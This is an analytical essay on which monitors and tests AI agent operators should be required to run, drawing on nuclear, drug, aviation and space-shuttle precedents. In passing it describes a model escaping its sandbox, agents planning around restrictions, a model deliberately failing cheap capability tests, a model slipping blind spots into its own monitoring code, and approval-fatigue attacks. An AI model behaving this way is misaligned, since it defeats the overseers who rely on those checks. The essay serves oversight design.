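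Operators can influence the second of these. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), on managing the risks of agents, describes Google Cloud's call for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. If a customer could restore a deleted database within minutes, an hourly check might be enough for deletions, but it wouldn't be enough for leaked passwords, because the operator can't take back what a stranger has already read.

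Taken literally, this criterion could require every check on an agent to run continuously, because an agent with internet access can almost always do something irreversible in a second. Regulators can avoid this by applying the criterion to each check separately, based on how fast the relevant harm develops.

### Incidents or risk analysis show that it matters

The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI had been wrong, before July 2026, to think its sandboxed tests needed less monitoring than its staff's coding agents. A criterion based on experience lets a regulator add a check after such an incident if the safety case left it out. US nuclear regulators have a criterion for this purpose.

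Risk analysis can justify a check before anyone gets hurt, but AI developers still do this analysis informally. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind considered three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) without rating their severity or likelihood in a structured way. For now, regulators would have to rely more on incidents and near misses.

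Choosing monitors in response to incidents could fill the list with checks for whatever went wrong most recently. After a widely reported accident, a regulator might even require a monitor that wouldn't have caught it. Before requiring a monitor, the regulator could test it on records of the accident and of other incidents that the monitor's designers haven't studied.

### Someone can act on the result in time

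*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that every monitored condition have a threshold, a required response, a deadline and a named authority who resolves the problem. An operator that records every command but leaves its alarms unchecked until Monday has no required response, deadline or named authority.

The response to an alarm can be milder than a full shutdown. The Singapore companion report describes IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by slowing the agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and permanently shuts the agent down only in critical cases. The milder steps do less damage when an alarm is false, which makes it easier to justify requiring the monitor.

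An operator could abuse this criterion by employing nobody to respond and then claiming that monitoring would be pointless. Regulators should treat the lack of a responder as a fault to correct. If a failure could cause serious harm and nobody can respond quickly enough, the operator should have to automate the response or remove the agent's ability to cause that harm. Aircraft manufacturers face a similar rule when no inspection can make a dangerous part safe enough.

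### Reasons to leave a check voluntary

A check can meet these criteria and still do more harm than good. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains three conditions that EU law places on regulatory measures. A measure must be suitable, meaning it serves a legitimate aim effectively enough. It must be necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well. And its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

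Mougan and colleagues apply these conditions to evaluations, but the conditions also make sense for monitors. Suppose a coding agent needs only five websites. If blocking all other sites would protect customers just as well as having a monitor read every page the agent visits, the monitor isn't necessary.

False alarms add to a monitor's burden and can also help attackers. The Singapore companion report cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that exploit "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many requests stop reading them closely. An attacker could set off dozens of false alarms before attempting anything serious. Requiring a person to review every alarm could therefore make an agent less safe if most alarms are false. Developers rarely publish their monitors' false-alarm rates, and regulators should ask for them before making a monitor compulsory.

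Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, while OpenAI put the extra computing at roughly 20%. Mougan and colleagues suggest weighing the burden against the company's size and capacity. They would also consider how far the company created its own constraints, so an operator that chose to launch with too few staff would have a weaker case for leniency.

They also suggest starting with cheap tests. To find out whether a model can exploit security flaws, an evaluator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If the model succeeds, the evaluator can move on to BountyBench or CyberGym, which are more realistic and more expensive. This saves money, but it works only if the model is trying, because a model that recognised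 the cheap test and deliberately failed would never be given the harder ones.

Compulsory checks also take staff away from other checks that might be better. Rao and colleagues report that attendees at the NIST workshops worried about the "streetlight effect", in which people look where data are easiest to find. The attendees also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to meet a target for it. For instance, if a regulator set a minimum refusal rate, an operator could meet it by making its agent refuse harmless requests.

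### What monitoring costs in privacy

A coding agent's monitor may read customers' passwords, private messages and plans for unreleased products. Other systems handle even more sensitive material. Bluemke and colleagues, whom NIST cites, give the example of language models in therapy apps.

The operator then has to store the data it has collected. According to the Singapore companion report, Google treats agents' logs as a target for attackers because they may contain sensitive inputs. Removing customers' names helps only partly. Chan and colleagues point out that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user.

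False alarms make the loss of privacy worse, because anyone who reviews one reads a harmless customer's work. A second automated monitor that dismisses most false alarms therefore protects privacy and saves staff time.

Operators can protect privacy further by looking only at aggregate figures, but they lose detail, a trade-off Tamkin and colleagues describe in their paper on Anthropic's Clio. Aggregate figures might show that agents had sent twice as much data as usual to outside servers, but not whose data it was.

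Compulsory monitoring is therefore easiest to defend when software does most of the reading, people see only what it flags, and the operator deletes the rest after a fixed period. That period can't be very short, because a customer may not discover a leak for months.

### Sorting eight checks

The table illustrates how the criteria might apply to the coding agent with internet access, if its operator rents the model from a developer. The last column shows a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about orders and can refund up to $50, but can't run commands or visit websites. The intervals are only examples, and a real operator would have to work from its own safety case.

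| Check | Coding agent | Main reason | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action monitor | Continuous | The safety case depends on it, and deleting a database takes a second | Periodic (daily review of refunds) |
| Misuse classifier | Continuous | A customer who asks for malware won't report it, and the agent could write it in minutes | Continuous |
| Reasoning monitor | Periodic (after each turn and at least every 30 minutes) | In past incidents, agents wrote down their plans to get around restrictions | Voluntary |
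| Network log | Continuous | After a leak, it shows where the data went | Voluntary |
| Refusal-rate tracking | Periodic (daily) | It can reveal an unannounced change to the model | Periodic (daily) |
| Dangerous-capability test | Event-triggered (after a change to the model or its tools, and at least every six months) | A new ability can stay hidden until someone misuses it | Voluntary |
| Bias audit | Voluntary | Little of the agent's work involves decisions about people | Periodic (every three months) |
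| User-satisfaction survey | Voluntary | Dissatisfied customers complain or leave | Voluntary |

The coding agent needs a misuse classifier as well as an action monitor because writing malware can involve the same commands as writing any other program. The classifier can detect the program's purpose from the request.

The reasoning monitor is the check whose frequency is hardest to set. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, so a check every half hour could have caught it in time. Other harmful plans take only minutes, so half-hourly checks are reasonable here only because the action monitor also examines every command. If the developer doesn't share the model's reasoning with the operator, the action monitor has to check for suspicious sequences of commands instead.

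A network log doesn't stop a leak by itself, but it is on the list because it helps an operator limit the harm afterward by cancelling stolen passwords and warning the people affected. The Singapore companion report recommends that continuous monitoring and drift detection run independently of the agent, and the log should too.

Tracking the refusal rate can alert the operator to an unannounced update that should have triggered a capability test. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and normally refuses 2% of them, or 200. If requests are independent, chance will rarely move that number by more than about 40, so a fall to 150 would suggest that something had changed. The model might have changed, or a customer whose requests were often refused might have left, so the operator should run the capability test rather than shut down the agent.

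*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) suggests running checks on a schedule and after changes to an agent's model, data sources, permissions or tools. Changes to tools matter because the developer's tests may not cover them. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument identified 11 components in a system like the one it described, including memory, tools and human reviewers. They found that DeepMind's evaluations had tested only the language model. An operator could reuse a developer's results for the model but would still have to test what the agent can do with its tools.

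The satisfaction survey is voluntary for both systems. Operators already have a commercial reason to run one, and an attendee at the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

Five of the eight placements change for the chatbot. The $50 limit on each refund replaces the continuous action monitor, provided the company also caps total refunds, since a thousand wrong refunds overnight would cost $50,000. The reasoning monitor and the capability test become voluntary because the chatbot has little to plan and no tools for hacking. The chatbot contacts only the company's own systems, so the network log would add little to the records those systems keep.

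The bias audit becomes compulsory because the chatbot might refuse refunds more often to customers who write in poor English. Each customer sees only one conversation, so nobody would notice the pattern without an audit. The coding agent could also cause this kind of harm if a customer used it to write recruitment software, but auditing that software would be more likely to find the bias than auditing the agent.

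If the company later let the chatbot run code, most of these placements would have to change back. Regulators should therefore base the list on what a system can do rather than what kind of product it is.

### How far the older methods transfer

AI developers can borrow the older industries' reasoning more easily than their calculations. Nuclear regulators start from an agreed set of accidents, and AI developers have no equivalent. DeepMind assumed that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. In response, the outside reviewers cited two disasters that required no concealment: Knight Capital and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A list of monitors based on that assumption might have focused on deceptive models and missed ordinary mistakes.

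Chemical and aviation engineers calculate test intervals from failure rates and a tolerable level of risk. DeepMind's argument contained no numerical risk target, and a failure rate measured on one model may not apply to the next. If a developer replaces its model every few months, the operator may never build up the run of successful tests that nuclear operators need before lengthening an interval again. Regulators can still base intervals on how quickly harm could develop and require extra checks after each change.

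Developers are also trying to give their models some of the abilities that would undermine a safety case. A model that understands its own situation is more useful as an agent, but it is more likely to recognise a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports this problem in tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Claude mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo no longer considered the results reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

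Unlike a pipe fitted with a leak detector, an AI agent may maintain the software that monitors it. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument describe how a misaligned model could add a small blind spot to a monitoring program, such as a rule that skips certain files, and how people checking the change might approve it because they trust AI-written code.

AI also lacks records linking each safety requirement to a check and its results. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), most papers on monitoring describe individual safeguards without linking them to requirements and evidence that an auditor could inspect. A regulator could require a monitor today but might struggle to tell whether it had kept the system safe enough.

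### Why monitors need new tests

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists that no fixed set of guardrails can resist every malicious prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The paper, which IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026, counts monitoring, logging and drift detection as guardrails, so its claim covers many of the checks in the table.

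The proof concerns statements of the form "no computer program of length n or less can produce this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, but infinitely many prohibited prompts, so the statement must be true of some prompts. If it could be proved for one of them, a program could search through prohibited prompts and possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then print the prompt. When n is large, this program can be much shorter than n, because it only has to contain a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits. It would then print a prompt that no program of length n or less can produce, which is a contradiction. So when n is large, no guardrail can verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of many.

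This shows that guardrails can't prove some facts about prohibited prompts. However, those facts concern the length of the program needed to produce a prompt, while a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. The search in the proof even assumes that the program can already identify prohibited prompts. The proof therefore doesn't establish that some malicious prompt will always get through. A simple counterexample to that claim is a guardrail that blocks every prompt, although it would also make the agent useless.

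The practical conclusion has better support. Vassilev points out that people can disguise a harmful request in practically endless ways, such as a poem or a role-play, and that nobody could test every prompt a modern model can accept. He also cites experiments by Zou and colleagues in which attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails to resist them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds.

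A compulsory retest of a monitor should therefore include attacks that the monitor hasn't seen. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of new attacks, and its developer keeps retraining it on the ones it misses and adding them to a standard test. Its score on that test could approach 100% while it still caught only 60% of new attacks. A regulator that saw only that score would badly overestimate the protection against new attacks. The standard test is still useful after an update, because it can show whether the classifier has stopped recognising attacks it used to catch.

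Operators should run both kinds of test whenever the model or the monitor changes, and should set a maximum time between tests in case they miss a change. They should also retest when someone discovers a new type of attack, even if the discovery happens at another company. Vassilev says that attackers usually need little time to reuse a weakness against other systems that share it, so this trigger will work only if companies warn one another.

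Because some attacks will still succeed, operators also need protections that work when a monitor is fooled. For example, they could give the coding agent a temporary password that opens only the files for its current task.

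## Should the choice follow written rules or case-by-case judgement?

A regulator could apply its criteria once and publish a list of the monitors and tests that every coding agent must have, or it could tell operators to monitor their agents adequately and decide later whether each operator did. Most AI laws are closer to the second approach. US nuclear regulators adopted written criteria after their lists had grown too long under looser wording.

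### When a rule is worth writing

The published list is a rule, because the regulator decides what the law requires before operators act. The duty to monitor "adequately" is a standard, because an inspector or judge decides afterwards what it required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to write, because the regulator has to study the problem first. A standard usually costs more to apply, because each operator, and anyone who reviews its decision, has to work out what the standard means for that operator's system. Rules are therefore better value when the same situation comes up often.

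Suppose a regulator would spend $2 million researching and writing a rule on monitors for coding agents, and each operator would spend $5,000 working out how to follow it. A standard requiring "adequate" monitors would cost $200,000 to write, but each operator would spend $50,000 on lawyers and engineers to decide what "adequate" meant. The table leaves out the cost of the monitors.

| | Rule | Standard |
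|---|---|---|
| 1,000 similar coding agents | $7 million | $50.2 million |
| Five unusual systems, such as an agent that operates a dam | About $2 million | $450,000 |

With these figures, the rule is cheaper than the standard if more than 40 operators have to follow it before it becomes obsolete. If 20 operators a year launch a certain kind of agent, a rule that lasts five years covers 100 launches and is worth writing, but if new models make it obsolete within a year, it covers only 20 and the standard is cheaper.

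Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely than standards if it was easier to find out what the rules required. This matters for a coding agent because a judge's later ruling that the monitoring was inadequate won't restore a deleted database.

Rules don't have to be long. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. "Check every command before it runs" is a very short rule. But a short rule will fit some systems badly. This one would burden an agent that can only read public web pages, and it would miss harm that an agent does through its written advice.

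### The case for starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, applied this debate to the developers of the most advanced AI. They write about "principles", which are much like Kaplow's standards. They suggest four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
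- How much does legal certainty matter?
- Do companies' incentives match the public interest?

They then assessed nine safety practices that the UK government had listed in 2023. They thought requirements for model evaluations should stay fairly abstract for now, because testing was still "more art than science" and the best way to draw out a model's abilities can vary between models. They wanted requirements for monitoring misuse to be abstract too, because the best techniques were likely to change. A standards body could set a goal, such as how well a model must resist attempts to get around its safeguards, but shouldn't specify the method. They accepted more specific requirements for what developers must report, since regulators already know roughly what to ask for.

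Their approach allows for how varied AI systems are and how quickly they change. A monitor that suits a coding agent may be useless for a therapy chatbot. The approach also discourages box-ticking. If a rule required a classifier on every request, an operator could comply with a cheap one that caught almost nothing. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emission limits in official tests but not on the road.

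A law that fixed today's tests in detail could require bad testing for years, because evaluators still have good reason to be modest about their methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

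Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, was more worried about waiting. Research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so he wanted companies to adopt rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He suggested that critics spend less time attacking the lack of rigour and more time checking how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions they listed.

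### Who checks the companies' judgement?

The main weakness in the case for principles is that the companies interpreting them have a financial interest in the result. Schuett and colleagues recognise this, and think that when companies' interests diverge from the public's, regulators need either specific rules or close oversight. They choose oversight. They want regulators to have investigative powers and enough expertise to correct bad practices, and suggest that some of the regulators' staff might work permanently in developers' offices. They expect requirements to become more specific as regulators learn, and accept that more rules might be better from the start if their own assumptions are wrong.

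The United States so far lacks most of this oversight. NPR reported that the White House accord was a sign that the government would not regulate for now. Without a capable regulator, each company decides for itself whether it has met a principle such as "monitor adequately".

Rules hold up better under commercial pressure because someone made the decision before a launch date was at stake. An engineer who wants to delay a launch because a monitor is failing can point to a rule. Under a principle, the engineer must persuade colleagues who want to launch that the remaining monitors aren't adequate. Rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector can quickly check whether a monitor examines every command, but experts could argue for months about whether the monitor is good enough.

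The speed of change in AI is a stronger objection to rules about how a monitor works than to rules about whether an operator must have one. A rule that operators must test every monitor after each model update, for example, would still make sense if probes replaced classifiers entirely. Regulators could therefore write rules now about which harms need a monitor, when operators must test it and who must respond to its alarms, and leave the choice of technique and the design of difficult tests to case-by-case judgement.

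### How the FDA structures its judgement

US drug regulation shows how a law can guide judgement without settling each case in advance. Section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA require a company to study a drug already on sale. The agency set out how it uses this power in *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011).

On the usual reading of the law, the FDA can order a study only if it first finds that its ordinary surveillance, which includes reports of side effects and its own analysis of health data, won't be enough to assess a serious risk. It can order a clinical trial only if a less demanding study wouldn't be enough either.

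In 2019 the FDA revised its draft guidance to explain what it considers when making these decisions (Mezher, *FDA Revises Guidance on Postmarketing Studies to Reflect ARIA System, SUPPORT Act*, 2019). According to ACRP's *FDA Revises Clinical Trial Expectations for Approved Drugs* (2019), reports of side effects may be enough for a new, serious reaction that is rare, happens soon after a patient starts the drug, and seldom happens otherwise. If a healthy young person's liver fails three days after the first dose, a doctor will probably suspect the drug and report it. If an older patient has a heart attack after two years of treatment, the doctor probably won't suspect the drug, because many older people have heart attacks anyway. The FDA might need a study to find out whether the drug raises the risk of heart attacks.

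Regulators could ask the same question about AI. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will notice within hours and know the cause, so complaints may be enough to reveal how often this happens. If the agent's code has slightly more security flaws than code written by people, no single customer is likely to notice, so regulators have a better reason to order a study.

Section 522 of the same law gives the FDA a similar power over medical devices, but with more specific criteria. It covers devices in the FDA's classes II and III, which are those of moderate and high risk. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarket Surveillance* (2002), a device can qualify in any of three ways:

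- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences
- it is meant to stay in the body for more than a year
- it is meant to support or sustain life outside a hospital or similar facility.

RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, also lists significant expected use in children as a reason for the FDA to order postmarket surveillance of a medical device, and adds that the surveillance is generally limited to 36 months. The FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022) says the agency can order surveillance when it approves or clears a device, or at any time afterwards.

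A pacemaker meets at least two of the Section 522 criteria, but this doesn't oblige its manufacturer to do anything until the FDA orders surveillance. The nuclear criteria are stricter, because anything that meets one of them must have a limiting condition. Section 522 lets the FDA skip devices it already understands well, but if the agency is short of staff or reluctant to act, a device that needs surveillance may never get it.

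Once the FDA orders a study, it has to make sure the company finishes it. Under section 505(o)(3), it can impose penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, and more if the violation continues. It has also drafted guidance on what counts as good cause for failing to comply. A $250,000 penalty is small for a drug that earns $1 million a day. The FDA's power to treat the drug as misbranded is probably a bigger threat, because companies can't legally sell misbranded drugs.

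The FDA's approach would be hard to use for most AI systems. The agency has a detailed file on each new drug and approves only dozens a year. An AI regulator might oversee thousands of agents and know little about any of them. If it had to show that ordinary surveillance was insufficient before ordering each monitor, operators that kept poor records would be the hardest to regulate.

### How Anthropic moved from fixed intervals to reports

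AI developers have tried fixed schedules for their own evaluations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023. It set the timing of repeat evaluations by growth in the computing power used for training and by a three-month interval.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it reviewed its compliance with the policy after a year. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It explained that the delay had given staff time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and it doubled the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed tests.

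This is a reasonable argument, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. But a grace period of a week or two would have covered a three-day delay. Anthropic could also have kept a cheap automated test every three months and run the thorough one every six. Under the nuclear programme for changing test intervals, an operator has to estimate the added risk before it can test less often, whereas Anthropic needed only to satisfy itself that the change was justified.

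The trigger based on computing power had a different problem. The policy called for a safety buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would still be safe if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold. The company found that its methods couldn't predict this with confidence and relied on rough estimates, which limited how reliable the numerical rule could be.

Anthropic also found it harder to tell when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this decision required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This covers some models that may not need a report, but the duty to write one does not depend on a difficult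 judgement by staff.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which requires a Risk Report every three to six months (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). These reports cover the models' abilities, how the models could cause harm, and the safeguards against that harm. The new policy also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

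Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach. The company says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on arguments that the model is safe. It also fears that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would determine how fast AI advances. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts".

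The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The criticism is fair on timing. A fixed interval for reports is weaker than a fixed interval for tests, because a company could publish a report on time based on old results. A good report would at least show how old the results were, and the policy aims for outside experts to review the report.

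By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them since February. Under Karnofsky's 2024 test, frequent revision would count in a company's favour, and several of the changes were clarifications or added checks. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. But a policy that a company can rewrite within weeks can't restrain it much when a deadline approaches, so somebody outside the company needs to approve changes that weaken the policy.

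### Combining rules and judgement

One mixed design makes certain checks compulsory but leaves their frequency to judgement. A regulator could require every operator of a coding agent to test its action monitor with new attacks, but let the operator choose the interval, up to a maximum of, say, three months. An operator that wanted a longer interval would have to show that its monitor had kept catching new attacks since the last change to the model. This allows for differences between systems without letting an operator extend an interval just because it missed a deadline.

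The regulator would have to set the maximum, because operators don't bear all the harm from a missed failure. Monitors for harm that can happen in seconds would still have to run continuously.

Another design is a default list of checks that operators must follow unless they can justify different ones. In the earlier example, suppose 950 of the 1,000 operators follow the list at $5,000 each, while the other 50 spend $50,000 each justifying different checks. Including the $2 million to write the list, the total is $9.25 million. That is more than the $7 million for a strict rule but far less than the $50.2 million for a standard, and the 50 unusual systems get checks that suit them. If half the operators departed from the list, the total would rise to $29.5 million, which would suggest that the regulator needed a better list.

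A default list also puts the burden of proof on the operator, whereas section 505(o)(3) puts it on the regulator. That makes sense for AI because the operator has the logs, the test results and the engineers who understand them. The regulator only has to judge a written argument. It can also publish its decisions so that the next operator with the same problem doesn't have to build the argument from scratch. After ten similar decisions, it could add the exception to the list.

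### Can outside evaluators make the judgement?

A third option is to have someone other than the operator or the government make the judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Italian news report *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* (Punto Informatico) says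 evaluators must be independent and, for example, shouldn't receive funding from the developer. If the funding condition applies to every evaluator, Accenture doesn't meet it.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR is much stronger. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish and can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

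On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims. One is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards. The safety case for a reasoning monitor depends on that claim, and no general rule could settle whether it is true of a particular model.

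Apollo will have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI is giving the evaluators only some of the access its own researchers have.

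Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened staff are less likely to tell an evaluator about a monitor that doesn't work.

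Embedded evaluators can investigate questions an inspector with a checklist would miss, such as whether a strange incident was isolated or part of a pattern. But they cannot make a company run a monitor. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. Those inspectors work for agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its criticisms.

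A law could give these judgements more force by requiring the developer to fix a monitor by a deadline, or stop relying on it, if an embedded evaluator found that it couldn't do what a safety case claimed. The evaluator would also need funding that the developer couldn't cut off, such as money from a levy on the whole industry.

There are too few evaluators to judge every company case by case. Six evaluators per company might be enough for a handful of frontier developers, whose systems are unusual and change quickly, but it would be impossible to assign that many to each of the thousands of businesses that run ordinary coding agents on rented models. A default list would be much cheaper for those businesses, and regulators could use the evaluators' findings at the frontier developers to help keep it up to date.

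## How should exemptions be granted, limited and ended?

A default list of checks works only if operators have a legitimate way to depart from it, because monitors break, tests run late, and some checks make no sense for some systems. Regulators can write exemptions, which are standing rules that exclude some systems, users or situations from a requirement. They can also grant waivers, which excuse a particular operator from a requirement. The table shows how the main forms of relief usually work.

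| Form | Who decides | What the operator must show | How long it lasts | Compensating measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of a category | Lawmakers, in advance | That its system belongs to the category | Until the law changes | Usually none |
| Size threshold | Lawmakers set it; the operator measures itself | A figure below the threshold | While the figure stays below | Usually none |
| Equivalent safeguard | The regulator, or the operator subject to inspection | That another check does the job as well | While the other check works | The other check |
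| Temporary allowance for a broken monitor | The regulator sets the terms; the operator applies them | That the terms cover this fault | Until a repair deadline | Conditions set in advance |
| Individual waiver | Usually the regulator | Special circumstances and an acceptable risk | Ideally until a set date | Whatever the regulator attaches |

Part 64, the US air-pollution rule, combines several of these. Its threshold leaves out equipment that couldn't pollute heavily even without a filter. It also doesn't apply to an emission limit if the factory's permit already specifies a continuous way of determining compliance with that limit. And it excludes many federal emission standards proposed after 15 November 1990, on the assumption that the EPA would build good monitoring into them. This last exclusion is the easiest to apply but the riskiest, because nobody has to check whether the assumption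 holds for a particular furnace.

### When required equipment breaks

Airlines would cancel many flights if every fault grounded an aircraft. The FAA therefore publishes master lists of equipment that may be out of order during a flight, and each airline writes its own minimum equipment list. According to NATA (2024), a trade body for aviation businesses, the FAA must approve the airline's list, which can't be less restrictive than the master list.

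The list sets a repair deadline for each item. According to Bentley (2017), each Category A item has its own limit, and airlines must repair Category B items within three days, not counting the day they discover the fault. Categories C and D allow 10 and 120 days, respectively.

Some items also carry conditions. If the smoke detection in a cargo hold isn't working, a typical entry lets the aircraft fly as long as the hold contains nothing that could burn. The airline then doesn't need another way to detect a fire there. Similarly, a coding agent whose action monitor had crashed could keep working for four hours if its internet access was cut off and it could edit only copies of the customer's files.

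These deadlines start when a fault is discovered, which may be long after it began. An AI operator that discovers its classifier has been broken for three weeks should therefore repair it and also search the logs from those weeks for harm.

Exemptions can also be applied to equipment that nobody has assessed. The FAA found that people were misapplying the exemption process to items added after an aircraft's original approval. It issued an interim policy in April 2018 and extended it until November 2019.

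### When a nuclear test is late

Nuclear plants have a small grace period for every repeated test. Under the NRC's published wording, staff have up to 1.25 times the stated interval to finish, so they can run a 31-day test almost eight days late.

In a 1987 letter, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted that when staff at a nuclear plant discover they have missed a test, they can wait up to 24 hours before treating the equipment as broken. Most tests find equipment working, and without the delay some plants would have had to start shutting down before anyone could run the test.

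The time limit for running a missed test after discovering it used to be 24 hours or the test's normal interval, whichever was shorter. In *Missed Surveillance Requirements*, Davis sent the NRC an industry proposal to make it whichever was longer. The NRC approved this for the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois after an application in November 2001. Staff there who discover a missed monthly test can take up to another month to run it, or up to another 18 months for a test due every 18 months.

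For any delay beyond 24 hours, staff must evaluate and manage the added risk. The NRC expects them to run the test at the "first reasonable opportunity" and not to use the delay as an "operational convenience". If they still haven't run it when the delay ends, they must immediately declare that the plant doesn't meet its limiting condition, which starts the deadlines for repair or shutdown.

The longer delay makes some sense for a test that requires shutting down a reactor, but it would be hard to justify for a classifier, which an operator can test in minutes while it runs.

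### Excusing a single operator

A nuclear operator with a problem that no list covers can request a specific exemption under section 50.12 of the NRC's regulations. The operator has to show special circumstances. It might argue that the rule wouldn't serve its purpose at this plant, that compliance would cost far more than the NRC expected when it wrote the rule, or that it needs only temporary relief and has tried in good faith to comply. Even if compliance is very expensive, the exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national security.

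A nuclear plant's operator sometimes needs an answer within hours. If obeying the plant's technical specifications would force an unnecessary shutdown, the operator can ask the NRC for enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce a requirement for a short period. The operator has to explain why continuing to run the plant wouldn't add to the risk and what precautions it will take. The NRC can still penalise the operator for whatever caused the problem, such as neglected equipment.

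Anaesthetists have even less time, so the doctor in charge can waive some monitors without anyone else's approval and does not have to give a written reason. This is a weak control, though it is easier to accept when the waiver covers one operation and the doctor is in the room throughout.

### How waivers became routine before Challenger

On several space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets. In July 1985, after gas burned through one ring and damaged its backup, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which required engineers to resolve the problem before the next launch. The manager in charge of the boosters then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On the next flight, Challenger's on 28 January 1986, the O-rings in a similar joint failed and all seven people on board died.

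The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that no system required every level of management to consider such waivers. Senior managers could therefore approve a launch without knowing about them.

Each safe return was weak evidence that the damage was tolerable, though it also seemed like confirmation. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, and by the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster can't rule out a true rate of one disaster in eight flights.

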